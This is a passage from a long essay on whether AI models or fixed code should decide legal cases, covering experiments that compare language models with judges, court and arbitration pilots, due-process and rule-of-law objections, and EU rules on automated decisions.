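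The cost and delay of human courts strengthen the case for machine judges. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles American government records, counted about 3.4 million pending cases in the immigration courts in August 2025. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had more than 78,000 open cases that June. Someone who waits years for a correct decision may lose most of its benefit. *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?* (Mystal, 2026) critically quotes Stephanos Bibas, a federal appeals judge who expects AI to "drive costs way down" and help people who now go without legal assistance.

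### Giving models the same cases as judges

Judges rarely decide identical cases under controlled conditions, and *The Judge Variable* (2025) notes that they tend to take offense when someone suggests their rulings are inconsistent. Two experiments did recruit American federal judges, and Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School have since given the same cases to AI models.

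In one of the original experiments, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal adapted from a real case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which had no legal relevance, and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the share who upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

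Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025) and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students in an earlier run. They then tried to make the model decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even by telling it to consider sympathy (*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

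Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary dispute that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. A judge in either Wyoming or South Dakota has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs a car accident. Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. South Dakota has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both parties lived. They varied the judge's state, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

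Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often the judges and each model reached the result that the experimenters counted as legally correct:

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges may not have been guessing, even though their score resembles the result of tossing a coin. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota, scoring 50 per cent overall. One who always chose the law of the parties' home state would get the same score. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux*, a French account of the study, describes the flaw in the design. The experimenters wanted to compare a rule with a standard,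 but the two also favoured different states' laws, so a preference for one law could look like obedience or disobedience. The breakdown by version is also rough, with only about eight judges for each.

Posner and Saran call the models formalist because they apply the law and disregard everything else. A litigant with a strong legal case but an unsympathetic story has reason to welcome this, as does anyone who agrees with Fuller that officials should follow the rules as announced. The case against formalism starts with the law students, who were formalists too. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Experienced judges may depart from the law because they have learned when following it leads to injustice.

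The experiments give that explanation only limited support. The judges in the war crimes case may have shown wisdom, or they may have favoured a man they liked, and there is no independent measure of justice to settle which. In the car accident case, sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges, so their departures from the law don't look like mercy for the more appealing party. Some may have been using the discretion that South Dakota's standard allows, but that can't explain their errors under Wyoming's rule, which allows none.

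A machine that applies the law strictly would still be dangerous wherever the written law produces a bad result that nobody intended. Posner and Saran had the AI model Claude draft the summary of their GPT-4o study. Claude suggested that AI might be valuable where strict application of rules is desirable, and Posner and Saran added in brackets that they were "skeptical that there are many such cases".

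*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), a larger and newer study, also found the models rigid. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while the humans balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less formalist, a little more success than Posner and Saran had. The models' decisions were also far less noisy than the humans', as one would expect from Sunstein's argument.

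Models are not formalist in every role, though. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had them act as jurors with assigned personal profiles in controversial criminal cases. They stuck to early impressions and decided partly by ideology or by affinity with the defendant. This shows that the instructions matter, but it is not evidence of how a model would act as a judge, because assigning a profile invites that behaviour.

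The wording of a legal question can change a model's answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, asked models to interpret legal texts and found that the answers varied greatly between models and between variants of a question, and that the models' agreement with human readers was weak to moderate. A model can give the same answer every time it is given the same file but a different one when someone rephrases the file. In court, the parties write much of what the judge reads, so a lawyer could try hundreds of phrasings on a copy of the model before filing the one that wins.

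### What the humans still do

Volokh suggested trying out AI judges in arbitration, where the parties can agree to use one. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit led by former Michigan chief justice Bridget McCormack, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes a decision-maker that would make mistakes, as judges do, but would have enough time for its cases. The association's program analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can revise before issuing the final decision. That review is important because courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds.

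About half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles are testing Learned Hand, a program that summarises motions, some of them hundreds of pages long, and can draft a tentative ruling in the judge's own style. The pilot runs into early 2027 and costs a little over $300,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The program checks each sentence against its sources and links to them. Judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it, but they don't have to tell the parties that they used the program.

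Both programs therefore advise a human, who at least formally makes the decision. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, worries that a judge who sees a proposed ruling before forming a view will lean towards it. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot raised the same concern.

If they are right, the pilot can't easily provide the evidence Volokh wants. He would let a program decide cases once judges consistently found its drafts persuasive. But a judge who adopts 95 per cent of the drafts may have been persuaded by them, or she may have started from the program's answer and seen no strong reason to change it. A fairer test would have her record her own decision before seeing the draft, but that would use up most of the time the program is supposed to save.

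### One judge for every case

Replacing thousands of judges with one model removes the differences between them, but it also repeats the same mistakes in every case. In the sentencing example, the program was more accurate than the judges, but it sentenced everyone to eight months too many, and no defendant could hope to be assigned a better judge. An appeal to another copy of the same model would repeat the trial's mistake, and a different model would help only if it made different mistakes.

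Disagreement among judges also helps people notice errors. *Refugee Roulette* revealed a problem because judges in the same building gave such different answers. If one program had refused 95 per cent of Colombians everywhere, the figures would have looked orderly. Mystal adds that companies can change a proprietary model in secret, in which case every future litigant would get the new version, perhaps without knowing it.

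Testing before use can catch some of these errors, but a test that relies on experts cannot catch errors the experts share. If most of the retired judges on Volokh's panel misread a statute in the same way, they will be persuaded by a program's opinion that repeats the mistake and may mark down one that gets the statute right. Replacing the panel with another model makes this worse. Salinas et al. found that a separate model could reliably extend their professors' ratings to further models, but in the Polish exam, automatic grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

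Volokh replies that we can hardly ask more of an opinion than that a panel of experienced judges accepts its reasoning. Some critics do ask for more, because they agree with *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that producing suitable words does not amount to legal interpretation. But even someone who cares only about results has reason to want more than the panel's approval. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character seems to have changed many of the judges' decisions, but their written reasons never mentioned it, so a panel reading them would not have found the problem. Spamann and Klöhn found it by changing a fact that should not matter and checking whether the result changed. Anyone with access to a machine judge could run the same test thousands of times before letting it decide a real case.

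## The case that law needs people who answer for decisions

Some legal scholars would object to replacing human judges with a machine even if it passed every test its developers could think of, including thousands of trials in which they changed an irrelevant fact and its decision stayed the same. They think even a correct decision can wrong the person it affects if she had no chance to argue, or if nobody will answer for it. Some of their arguments apply mainly to fixed code and others mainly to learned models. Several support a right of appeal without showing that a human must decide every case.

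### A chance to argue

Fuller's eight requirements do not include a hearing. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2011) thinks they leave out much of what people want when they call for the rule of law. Lawyers for the detainees at Guantanamo Bay, for example, wanted hearings at which their clients could answer the evidence against them. Waldron therefore adds ten procedural requirements that a government should meet before it imposes a penalty or other serious loss. They include an impartial tribunal, an independent judge with legal training, a right to confront witnesses, reasons that respond to the arguments, and some right of appeal.

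Waldron argues that applying a rule to a person is unlike deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house", because the person has her own view of what she did and whether the rule covers it. A court respects her by hearing and responding to that view. She can also dispute what the law means, for instance by showing that her reading of a rule better fits the rest of the legal system. Ana's complaint that a broken bicycle does not count as delivered is an argument of this kind.

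Waldron concedes that hearings make the law less certain. If a good argument can change how a court reads a rule, nobody can be sure in advance how the rule will apply. He thinks the rule of law requires both certainty and argument, and that the tension between them is largely unavoidable. A defender of rule by protocol would choose certainty, and so would the miller, who doesn't want a judge to find a new meaning in his 20-coin tax. But much of the law consists of standards such as "reasonable care", which people can apply only by thinking about what is reasonable, so the law can't always provide the certainty the miller wants.

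This objection is strong against fixed code, which cannot consider arguments, but weaker against a language model, which can read Ana's submission and reply to each point. The principle that someone must hear her does not settle whether the listener must be human.

Frank Pasquale (2021) argues in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* that law needs people who answer for decisions. In all but trivial or routine cases, he would guarantee a chance to explain one's case, a human judgment, an explanation of that judgment and an appeal. He cites an American precedent, *Morgan v. United States*, for the principle that whoever hears a case must decide it. That principle would rule out having an official interview a claimant and then letting a program decide from the answers. Pasquale acknowledges that, as far as he can tell, no highest court has decided whether due process requires a human. He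 infers the requirement from a line of cases in which humans always confronted humans, but the inference is weak because the judges in those cases had no machine to consider.

He has a better argument about consent, which defenders of rule by protocol rely on heavily. He imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let it monitor their social media accounts. A learned model would use their posts to classify them as fit or unfit for work, and those classified as fit would lose their benefits without appeal. Many libertarians would let claimants accept this deal, but Pasquale would not, because it removes the protection that made the benefit secure. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot avoid due process by writing weak procedures into an entitlement, but Pasquale thinks it is less clear whether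 a state could avoid it through a separate deal.

Ana's consent to the escrow contract is easier to defend than the claimant's. Ana risks 100 tokens on one purchase and can buy a bicycle elsewhere. The claimant risks the income she lives on, and she has to decide whether to consent before she knows how the program will interpret a photograph of her at a wedding. Pasquale gives a good reason to limit which appeals people can sign away, but that reason doesn't justify banning all waivers.

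### Following a rule and matching its results

Volokh thinks it does not matter whether a machine judge really follows legal rules, provided that its opinions persuade people who expect it to follow them. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, replies by distinguishing conforming to a rule from complying with it. A driver whose car is too slow to break the speed limit conforms to the limit, while one who checks his speedometer and slows down complies with it. Similarly, a machine's decisions might match the law without the law having guided them.

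Tasioulas cares about the difference because he thinks the rule of law mainly serves people's rational autonomy, by which he means their capacity to step back from their inclinations, weigh reasons and act on them. People use the announced law when they decide what to do. To respect that, officials should base their decisions on the same law and explain them in terms that the people affected can check and dispute. If a decision matches the law for some other reason, a litigant has less assurance that the next one will match too.

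He identifies several ways a learned model can fall short. The owner may keep the explanation secret, or nobody may understand the model. Where an explanation exists, it may be too technical for the litigant to follow, or it may be of the wrong kind. One model learned to distinguish wolves from huskies based partly on snow in the picture, which often gives the right answer for a bad reason. A program called Lex Machina predicts the outcomes of American patent cases from data such as the names of the judges and law firms. A court that used it to decide cases might often reach the legally correct result, but having a weaker law firm is not a legal reason for losing.

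Volokh's machine would at least give a legal opinion with each decision. Tasioulas calls such an opinion "fool's gold" if it played no part in producing the decision, and notes that in some systems a separate program writes the explanation afterwards.

Human judges have the same problem, as the war crimes experiment suggested. Tasioulas admits that judges may often rationalise decisions after making them, but he answers that a human judge's stated reasons could at least be the real ones, so we can reasonably hope that they are. That hope doesn't help a litigant whose judge disliked her. Nor can anyone retest a judge with one fact changed, as developers can with a model, because the judge would remember the case. In practice, people may therefore have only a small advantage over learned models in giving honest reasons.

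The complaint about reasons mostly doesn't apply to fixed code. The escrow program paid Ben because the courier's report arrived in time, as the published terms required. Tasioulas himself suggests that older expert systems, whose rules people can state in ordinary language, might ease the difficulty. The complaint is therefore mainly an objection to using learned models as judges, and rule by protocol usually relies on fixed code instead.

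### Someone to stand behind the decision

According to Tasioulas, even a program that applied the law for the right reasons could not take responsibility for its decisions as a human judge can. A judge commits herself to the law, to applying it faithfully, and to a particular decision as the one it requires, so the litigants can hold her answerable for that decision. A program cannot step back and consider whether to make such a commitment. Tasioulas thinks disappointed litigants can value the judge's having taken responsibility even if they are sure she got the case wrong.

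Tasioulas compares this to the two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. One treats slaves, prescribing by trial and error and explaining nothing, while the other treats free citizens, discussing the illness with the patient, learning from him and persuading him to accept the treatment. A trial can likewise be a kind of dialogue, in which a citizen and an official both reason about the law that binds them. The comparison is attractive, but a judge with three minutes for each case may explain as little as the doctor who treats slaves.

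There is a little evidence that people facing judgment want a human judge. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer one even though they know a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would rather have an algorithm pass sentence. Her remark is an impression, not a survey, and does not explain why the offenders prefer a human. Some may want a person to take responsibility for judging them, but others may hope that a human will be more lenient.

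Supporters of machine judges can say that people remain answerable, because people design the system, choose its training data and decide to use it. Tasioulas agrees that this is important, but thinks answering for a system differs from answering for a decision. An official who can show that a benefits program is right 97 per cent of the time has given the public a good defence of the program, but she has not explained to a woman it wrongly refused why that refusal should stand.

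Whether answerability is worth keeping depends on what must be given up for it. If human judges wrongly refused ten asylum seekers in every hundred and a program wrongly refused five, keeping the judges would send five more people back to danger so that all hundred had someone to hold answerable. Few of the hundred would choose that. If the error rates were nearly equal, answerability could reasonably be the deciding reason to keep the judges. Tasioulas recommends weighing answerability against accuracy and speed separately for each use, and does not claim that it always outweighs them.

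Under rule by protocol, a designer could explain and apologise for a wrong decision, but an official who can change the result is answerable in a much stronger sense.

### Judges who could have been judged

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whom Pasquale quotes at length, give a different reason for wanting human judges. They argue that judgment in a liberal democracy should be "role-reversible", meaning that whoever judges should also be liable to be judged. A judge who could one day be a defendant has reason to take a prison sentence seriously. The defendant can regard the court as something that citizens run together, in which he happens to be the one judged this time. A program cannot trade places with him because it cannot go to prison or lose its home.

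Brennan-Marquez and Henderson maintain that having people answer for decisions matters even if it doesn't make the decisions more accurate. Pasquale adds that people deserve to plead their case to someone who can feel what it would mean to lose a benefit or go to prison.

But real judges are often safe from the judgments they give. An American judge who refuses someone asylum is not at risk of deportation to Colombia, and a well-paid judge is unlikely to need the disability benefit she cuts off. Role reversal describes juries much better, since almost any citizen might serve on one or face one. A defender of rule by protocol could also argue that the people who write the code have to live under it. That would make the lawmakers' role reversible, but there would still be no judge to trade places with.

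The argument is most convincing for criminal punishment, where a community does something terrible to one of its members and may owe him a judge who shares his vulnerability. It would be odd to insist on such a judge for a refund on a late train. Even in criminal cases, the argument supports wider use of juries at least as strongly as it supports the professional judges most courts now use.

### When a rule enforces itself

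*Introductory Address*, Mireille Hildebrandt's (2023) position paper for a conference on computational law, argues that the gap between a rule and its enforcement protects people, because it lets an independent court decide what the rule means. Without that gap, whoever wrote the rule would also settle its meaning and so act as judge in their own case. Hildebrandt therefore rejects the view that the rule of law means executing every rule without exceptions, an ideal that code comes close to meeting.

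Suppose a ministry makes a rule that claimants who miss an appointment lose a month's benefit, and a woman misses hers because she is in hospital. The ministry may think the rule covers her, but a court could hold that people "miss" an appointment only if they could have attended it. If the ministry writes the rule in code that stops the payment, its reading takes effect before anybody outside the ministry has considered it.

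*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a similar case in Colorado, where a benefits system applied more than 900 rules without the public comment that American agencies must normally seek. The programmers had in effect made new law by mistake. The system cut off breast cancer patients from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised.

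A defender of rule by protocol can reply, as in the commitment argument, that fixed code binds the ministry too. That prevents later interference, but it doesn't correct a bad interpretation that the ministry wrote into the code at the start. A court could review the code before launch, so that someone independent had approved the interpretation, but the judges would have to foresee cases like that of the woman in hospital.

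Hildebrandt also believes that law is fundamentally incomputable. The meaning of ordinary language keeps changing, while code stays as it was written. She acknowledges that some rules might suit automation, which could make the law faster and more predictable, but she worries that people would be less able to contest decisions.

Her account of the rule of law requires checks on state power, a right to contest decisions before an independent court, and judges who have the last word on what the law means. The argument counts directly against rule by protocol, which removes the court. It doesn't show that a human must decide every case, because a system in which software makes the first decision and a court can reverse it could satisfy all three requirements.

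Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, is concerned with software that prevents a breach instead of responding to one, which he calls technological management. In an example from Tasioulas, a lender disables a borrower's car as soon as she misses a payment. People can decide whether to obey an ordinary rule, but technology that closes off an option takes that decision away. Tasioulas regards this as a special challenge to human dignity.

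Rule by protocol can either punish violations or make them impossible. A program that automatically fines speeding drivers still lets a man speed to hospital with a bleeding passenger and pay afterwards. A car that can't exceed the limit removes that choice. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*, Lord Sales (2021), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, borrows a comparison from Susskind. Someone playing Patience with real cards can try a move outside the rules, but the computer version doesn't allow it. Sales fears that code will freeze existing power relations, because law usually develops through small changes as people apply it.

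People accept many physical barriers to breaking rules, however. Hardly anyone feels insulted by a locked bank vault or by bollards that keep cars off a pavement, and the freedom to choose whether to commit murder has little value. Being able to disobey matters mostly when a rule is unjust, as it was for the civil rights campaigners O'Hara mentions, or in an emergency the rule-makers did not expect. Every large body of rules will have some cases like these, so Brownsword's concern is a good reason not to make all breaches impossible, but it doesn't rule out preventing particular ones or automating penalties.

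### Legitimacy

People might widely refuse to accept a machine's decisions even if those decisions are good. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Gilad Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that those who hold power over them exercise it rightfully. He points to social media companies, which gave huge numbers of people a way to publish, though the public still questioned what right a few companies had to govern speech.

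Abiri argues that people who can't understand why a system acted will find even its accurate decisions arbitrary. He draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept decisions against them more readily when the authorities explain themselves and show neutrality and respect. Some systems are hard to understand because the statistics are complex, and others because a company keeps the details secret. Abiri suggests that operators could publish stable principles, send short letters in plain language after important decisions, and provide a predictable way to get an impartial review, rather than explain every output.

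Publishing code keeps the rules from being secret, but they can still be too complex to understand, and people may not accept the results. Anyone with the skill could have read The DAO's code before investing, yet most of Ethereum's network refused to accept what it allowed the attacker to do. Many of those who refused also had money at stake.

This argument is about what people believe, so it works better as a prediction than as a moral objection. A widespread feeling that a system is arbitrary doesn't prove that it is. People might trust a biased program because it looks scientific, or reject a fair one because they dislike computers. In either case, a government has practical reasons to care, since it depends on voluntary compliance.

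Calo and Citron make a different claim about legitimacy, which is about whether the power of American government agencies is justified, not what the public believes about them. The US Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress. The usual defence of delegating so much power to agencies is that the world is complicated, and that agencies have expertise and can adapt quickly. They argue that an agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand gives up both, and with them the reason for entrusting it with the power.

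Calo and Citron's leading example is Arkansas, which in 2016 replaced nurses' home assessments of disabled people with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced one amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked, and its designers and vendors could not or would not explain it. Calo and Citron write that if agencies only buy and run software, Congress could deal with the vendors itself.

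Calo and Citron add that the cases they know of came from lawsuits and are probably the worst ones, although many other failures may never have been litigated. Officials could also learn how their systems work and build in room for discretion. Calo and Citron object to automation that replaces expertise without adding any, but they do not want agencies to give up technology. They praise a system that helped the police in Charlotte, North Carolina, identify officers at risk of misconduct.

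The argument applies best to decisions that need expertise, such as how many hours of care a disabled man requires. It applies much less to an office that collects a flat fee. Legislatures delegate to agencies partly because they can't foresee changing conditions, and writing in code would not improve their foresight. This weakens a reply that a defender of rule by protocol might make, which is to welcome the conclusion, abolish the agencies and have the legislature write the code.

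### Equity and mercy

Aristotle observed that lawmakers cannot predict every case to which a general rule will apply. He thought whoever applies the rule should therefore correct it when following its words would defeat its purpose. Lawyers call this equity. An example is excusing an ambulance driver from a speeding fine, because the rule was never meant to stop ambulances. Equity differs from mercy, which is leniency towards someone who deserves a harsher result, such as halving a thief's sentence because he is dying.

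Lord Sales, who first lectured on the subject in 2019, warns that people may feel powerless before a machine that will consider neither. He argues that, for now, equity is far harder to build into code than to leave to human judgment. He expects that future AI may manage it, perhaps by recognising hard cases and referring them to people, or even by deciding them as well as a judge does. The rigidity that Katz and Zamir found suggests that the language models they tested fell short of this, though developers have since replaced those models.

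Immanuel Kant rejected the idea that courts should do equity, and called equity "a mute divinity". In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he discusses a servant who receives his agreed wages at the end of the year in money that has lost much of its value. Kant agreed that the servant had suffered a wrong of a sort, but thought a court could not help him, because the contract did not cover inflation and the judge therefore had no definite basis for an award. He was harsher about mercy, and regarded sparing criminals as a grave injustice unless the crime was against the sovereign himself.

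The escrow program treats Ana much as Kant's judge would treat the servant. Tasioulas, who has defended equity and mercy elsewhere, thinks there can be good reasons to depart from a rule in a particular case, and that a careful judge can identify them. He criticises Sunstein and his co-authors for treating such departures as inherently noisy. Excusing the ambulance driver, for example, adds no noise if every judge would do the same.

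Whether officials should have the power to make exceptions depends partly on how well they use it. Suppose a rule gives an unjust result in 20 of every 1,000 cases, and an official who can make exceptions would correct 16 of them. If she also makes unjust exceptions in more than 16 of the other 980 cases, or about 1.6 per cent, the fixed rule does less injustice overall, assuming that each injustice is equally bad. An honest official could easily stay below that rate. One who takes bribes might not, which is why Szabo's worries about trusted officials are relevant. An appeal court could reduce the number of unjust exceptions by reviewing them.

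Mercy is a weaker argument for human judges than equity is. Where lawmakers agree on a ground for leniency, they can write it into the rules, as Tasioulas notes that sentencing guidelines do with repentance. A program could apply that rule if it could detect whether the repentance was sincere. But it could not show mercy as a free act by someone entitled to refuse it. Some people value mercy of that kind, but a prisoner whose judge was in an unforgiving mood might reasonably prefer the rule.

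### A right to a better decision

Many governments accept that people should have some protection from machine decisions. According to *The right to human decision* (2026), the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed review by humans with final authority over important decisions. In the main academic reply, *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq observed that European law had embraced such a right and American law was moving towards one, though no jurisdiction had defined it precisely.

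According to *A Right to a Better Decision* in The Regulatory Review, Huq examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. He suggested that people should demand better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Langford (2020) similarly argues that critics of automated government should rely on evidence and compare machine failures with human ones.

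This reply works against anyone who compares a real machine with an ideal judge. Human judges also hide their reasons, ignore arguments and fail to make exceptions when they should. If a machine could hear people out, explain itself and handle unusual cases better than the available judges, most complaints about hearings, reasons and equity would become arguments for using it.

Answerability and role reversal are harder to reduce to a demand for better decisions, because their defenders value them apart from results. Tasioulas supports this view with the example of a woman choosing a life partner, who has reason to make the choice herself even if a government data analyst would choose more wisely. The example shows that people care about more than good results, but it doesn't apply easily to courts. The woman values making her own decision, and a litigant doesn't decide his own case whether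 the judge is a person or a program.

Huq's alternative does not support rule by protocol either. Suppose a program stops a man's disability benefit and he claims that a better system would have continued it. Somebody has to decide what counts as better, examine his evidence and order the payments to resume if his claim succeeds. A different machine might do some of this, but if nobody can reverse the first decision, he cannot enforce his right.

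## Automating decisions while keeping a human appeal

The man whose disability benefit stopped needs someone who can restart it, but he does not need a human to have made the first decision. Some writers therefore want governments to automate first decisions and let anyone who objects appeal to a person. Most people do not object to most decisions, so this would keep much of the speed and low cost of automation. It protects people only if those with good grounds appeal, and if whoever hears them is able and willing to overturn the software's decision.

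### Hearings after a computer has decided

By 2008, American agencies were already using programs that ended people's Medicaid and food stamps and identified parents for state offices to pursue for child support. In *Technological Due Process*, published that year, Danielle Citron argued that the people affected often had a right to a hearing that was worth very little.

Appeals failed partly because of poor notice. A woman who learns only that she is no longer eligible for food stamps can't tell whether to dispute her income, the size of her household or the rule itself. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, so officials could not reconstruct the decisions either. Some parents whom a program wrongly listed as owing child support never heard about it, and courts ruled against them by default.

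The other reason was that hearing officers tended to assume the computer was right. This matters most when programmers have accidentally changed a rule while translating it into code, because an officer will correct the error only if they apply the written rule afresh instead of trusting that the program did.

Citron wanted agencies to build audit trails into their automated systems and give people the relevant part with the notice of a decision. Hearing officers would learn how such systems fail and would have to explain in detail any reliance on the computer's decision. She also wanted agencies to test their systems for errors, because she thought individual hearings would miss many of them. These remedies would help most with code that follows fixed rules. An audit trail for a learned model can record the data that went in and the score that came out, but there may be no rule connecting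 them that anyone could check.

### How much procedure a decision deserves

A full hearing for every parking fine would cost far more than the fines. American courts decide how much procedure the government owes a person by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976:

1. The private interest at stake, which is roughly how much the person could lose.
2. The risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it.
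3. The government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

Judges weigh these factors without using numbers, but invented ones can show how the test works. Suppose that holding a hearing before a decision takes effect costs $200 and reduces the risk of error from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If a woman wrongly loses her benefit, falls behind on her rent and is evicted, she loses $10,000 in total. A driver who wrongly gets a parking fine loses $40.

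| | Benefit cut | Parking fine |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong decision | $10,000 | $40 |
| Errors the hearing prevents | 6 in 100 | 6 in 100 |
| Average value of the hearing | $600 | $2.40 |
| Cost of the hearing | $200 | $200 |

The woman, unlike the driver, should get her hearing first, but the driver might still deserve a cheap review if he asks for one. Suppose 30 per cent of the drivers who object are right, and an official can check for $10 by looking at a photograph of the parking space. The review is then worth $12 on average, because people who object are more likely than others to have a good case.

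The timing of a hearing also matters. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ended someone's welfare payments. Six years later, when George Eldridge lost his Social Security disability payments without a prior hearing, the Court held that a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, was enough. It thought a disabled worker was less likely to be destitute than a person on welfare, and that medical reports made errors less likely. In the example, if a quick appeal with back pay reduced the woman's loss to $1,000, a prior hearing would be worth only $60, less than it would cost, though back pay comes too late for a family with no savings.

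Citron objected that the test works badly for software. Suppose an expert would charge $60,000 to examine a benefits program, with a 20 per cent chance of finding a mistake that has cost each affected claimant $3,000. For one claimant the examination is worth $600, so a court would refuse to order it. If the mistake affects 2,000 claimants, the examination is worth $1.2 million, but a court that considers each case separately could still refuse it every time.

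*Mathews* allows a possible answer, because judges applying it must consider how a procedure performs across cases in general, not only in the one before them. A court could therefore count all 2,000 claimants. But they would benefit only if the agency had to correct the program for everyone after one of them won. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes a similar argument about the government's interests, that one person's challenge can reveal an error throughout a system and save money later. The agency would not get that saving if it paid the winner but left the program unchanged.

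### What a right to contest contains

American proposals for regulating AI have concentrated on checking whole systems, for example through audits, and have mostly left out ways for individuals to challenge decisions. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They classify procedures for contesting decisions by whether they follow precise rules or a looser standard that somebody interprets later, and by whether the law gives the person only a process or also a substantive right to a particular result.

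The Fair Credit Billing Act, an American law they use as a case study, is near the precise end. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles. Until then, it can't try to collect the disputed amount. The law also lists what counts as a billing error. A buyer who paid by card for a bicycle that never came would have grounds for a dispute, a deadline for the answer and the use of her money while she waited. Ana had none of these once she had paid into the escrow contract.

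European data protection law lets people contest certain automated decisions but sets no detailed procedure for doing so. The general wording can suit cases as different as a refused loan and a rejected job application, but it leaves the company that made the decision to work out what a challenge involves.

An appeal may achieve little if the law does not give the reviewer a definition of a wrong decision. A bank can hear a rejected borrower's appeal, agree that its model used her data correctly and refuse her again, since nobody has a right to a loan. If the law forbids refusals based on race, she can try to prove that the bank refused her for that reason.

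### The law in Europe and Britain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

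Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency could have denied making any decision, and the bank could have said it did not know how the score was calculated.

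A second ruling concerned what the person must be told. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her credit automatically. The court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. That would show her what would have to change for her to be accepted, but it might not help her overturn the refusal.

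The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The change would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Member states appear to have rejected the idea. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed its apparent removal from an early compromise text. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. That summary and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* both list several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. Negotiations with the European Parliament had to wait until it adopted its own position, so the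 existing Article 22 still applies.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, for example in hiring or public benefits. Unlike Article 22, it applies even when a human made the final decision. The person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but Article 86 gives them no right of appeal. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its start date is now unclear because the EU has postponed the main duties on such systems to 2 December 2027, under an agreement described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Article 86 is not one of those duties, but it depends on the same classification of systems as high-risk, so a company might argue that nobody can use it before then.

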